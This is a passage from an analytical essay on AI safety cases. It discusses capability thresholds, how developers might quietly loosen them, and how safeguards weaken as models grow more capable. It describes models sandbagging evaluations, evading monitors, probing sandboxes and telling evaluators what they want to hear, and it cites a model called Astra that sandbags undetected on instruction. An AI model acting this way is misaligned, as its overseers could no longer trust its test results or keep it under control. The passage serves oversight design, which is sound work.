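The most obvious objection is that a developer will change the limits as soon as a valuable model exceeds them, because the incentive to do so is strong. OpenAI has said that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and A News reports that the company cited this disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The limits could also change through practical drift, without anyone intending it. A team that relaxes its margin from four to three and sees no incident will find it easier to relax it to two.

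A developer could also keep a model in the lowest band with a less conspicuous change that leaves the margin at four. It could measure *C* at a 10% success rate instead of 1%, use lighter fine-tuning before the test, or drop a short plan from the list that determines *R*.

Some changes are justified, so banning all of them would be a mistake. Better safeguards can raise *R*, and a harder test can replace a poor one. InfoCom reports that the industry-wide capability limits OpenAI proposes would be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into rigid standards at all, because the method's strength is that people can argue from the particular context.

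A reasonable compromise is to fix the triggers and leave the response open to argument. The developer would record the limits, the definitions of *C* and *R*, and the test procedure before testing a new model. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what its agents do, and a developer could store its limits the same way. If it later changed a definition, it would report which band the model falls into under both the old and new definitions. Readers could then see whether the case had moved into a safer band only because the definition changed.

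Someone also needs a reason to enforce the rules. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training runs require a dissenting report, give leaders a veto, and make safety part of the responsible leaders' performance reviews. These measures are sensible, but everyone involved still works for the company that wants to release the model. Outside evaluators would help if they received the recorded limits before the results. The method can't stop a determined developer from ignoring its own case, but it can make that decision visible.

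Feakins and colleagues also describe a broader complaint from Greenblatt, that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. The risk is real if staff treat the bands as boxes to tick. But the method requires them to make a new measurement of *C* for each model, which is exactly the evidence that a persuasive document could most easily leave out.

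### When the fallbacks weaken too

A harder objection is that the same growth in ability may undermine the replacements. A model that can plan for an hour in its activations will probably also be better at making its actions look ordinary, finding holes in a sandbox and telling evaluators what they want to hear. The developer would then be replacing one failing argument with several others that are also failing.

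Astra provides some evidence for this. It can sandbag undetected when told to, so a test might understate *C* just as the monitors were becoming less reliable, and the review might then never start. OpenAI also says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. That weakens any restriction that relies on software.

Suppose that monitors miss 45% of plans and access controls fail against 10%. If the failures are independent, 4.5% of plans get past both. If the monitors also miss every plan that gets past the controls, the figure is 10%, and the monitors add no protection. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show which case holds, so a red team has to attack the combination, using the new model at its full ability.

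The developer can reduce the overlap by choosing safeguards that fail for different reasons. Detecting sabotage in code depends on a monitor being capable enough to notice it. A computer with no network connection, or a payment limit enforced by a separate institution, doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model's plans. These safeguards can still fail, for instance if the model persuades someone to remove them, but an extra half hour of silent reasoning weakens them less than it weakens a monitor that judges whether actions look suspicious. The depth indicator also helps, because sandbagging can't affect it.

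If the combined safeguards still fall short, the final step is to withhold the model or stop its training. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale to gather more evidence of alignment. A developer should include this step in the safety case along with the milder ones, and name the result that would trigger it and the person who has to act.
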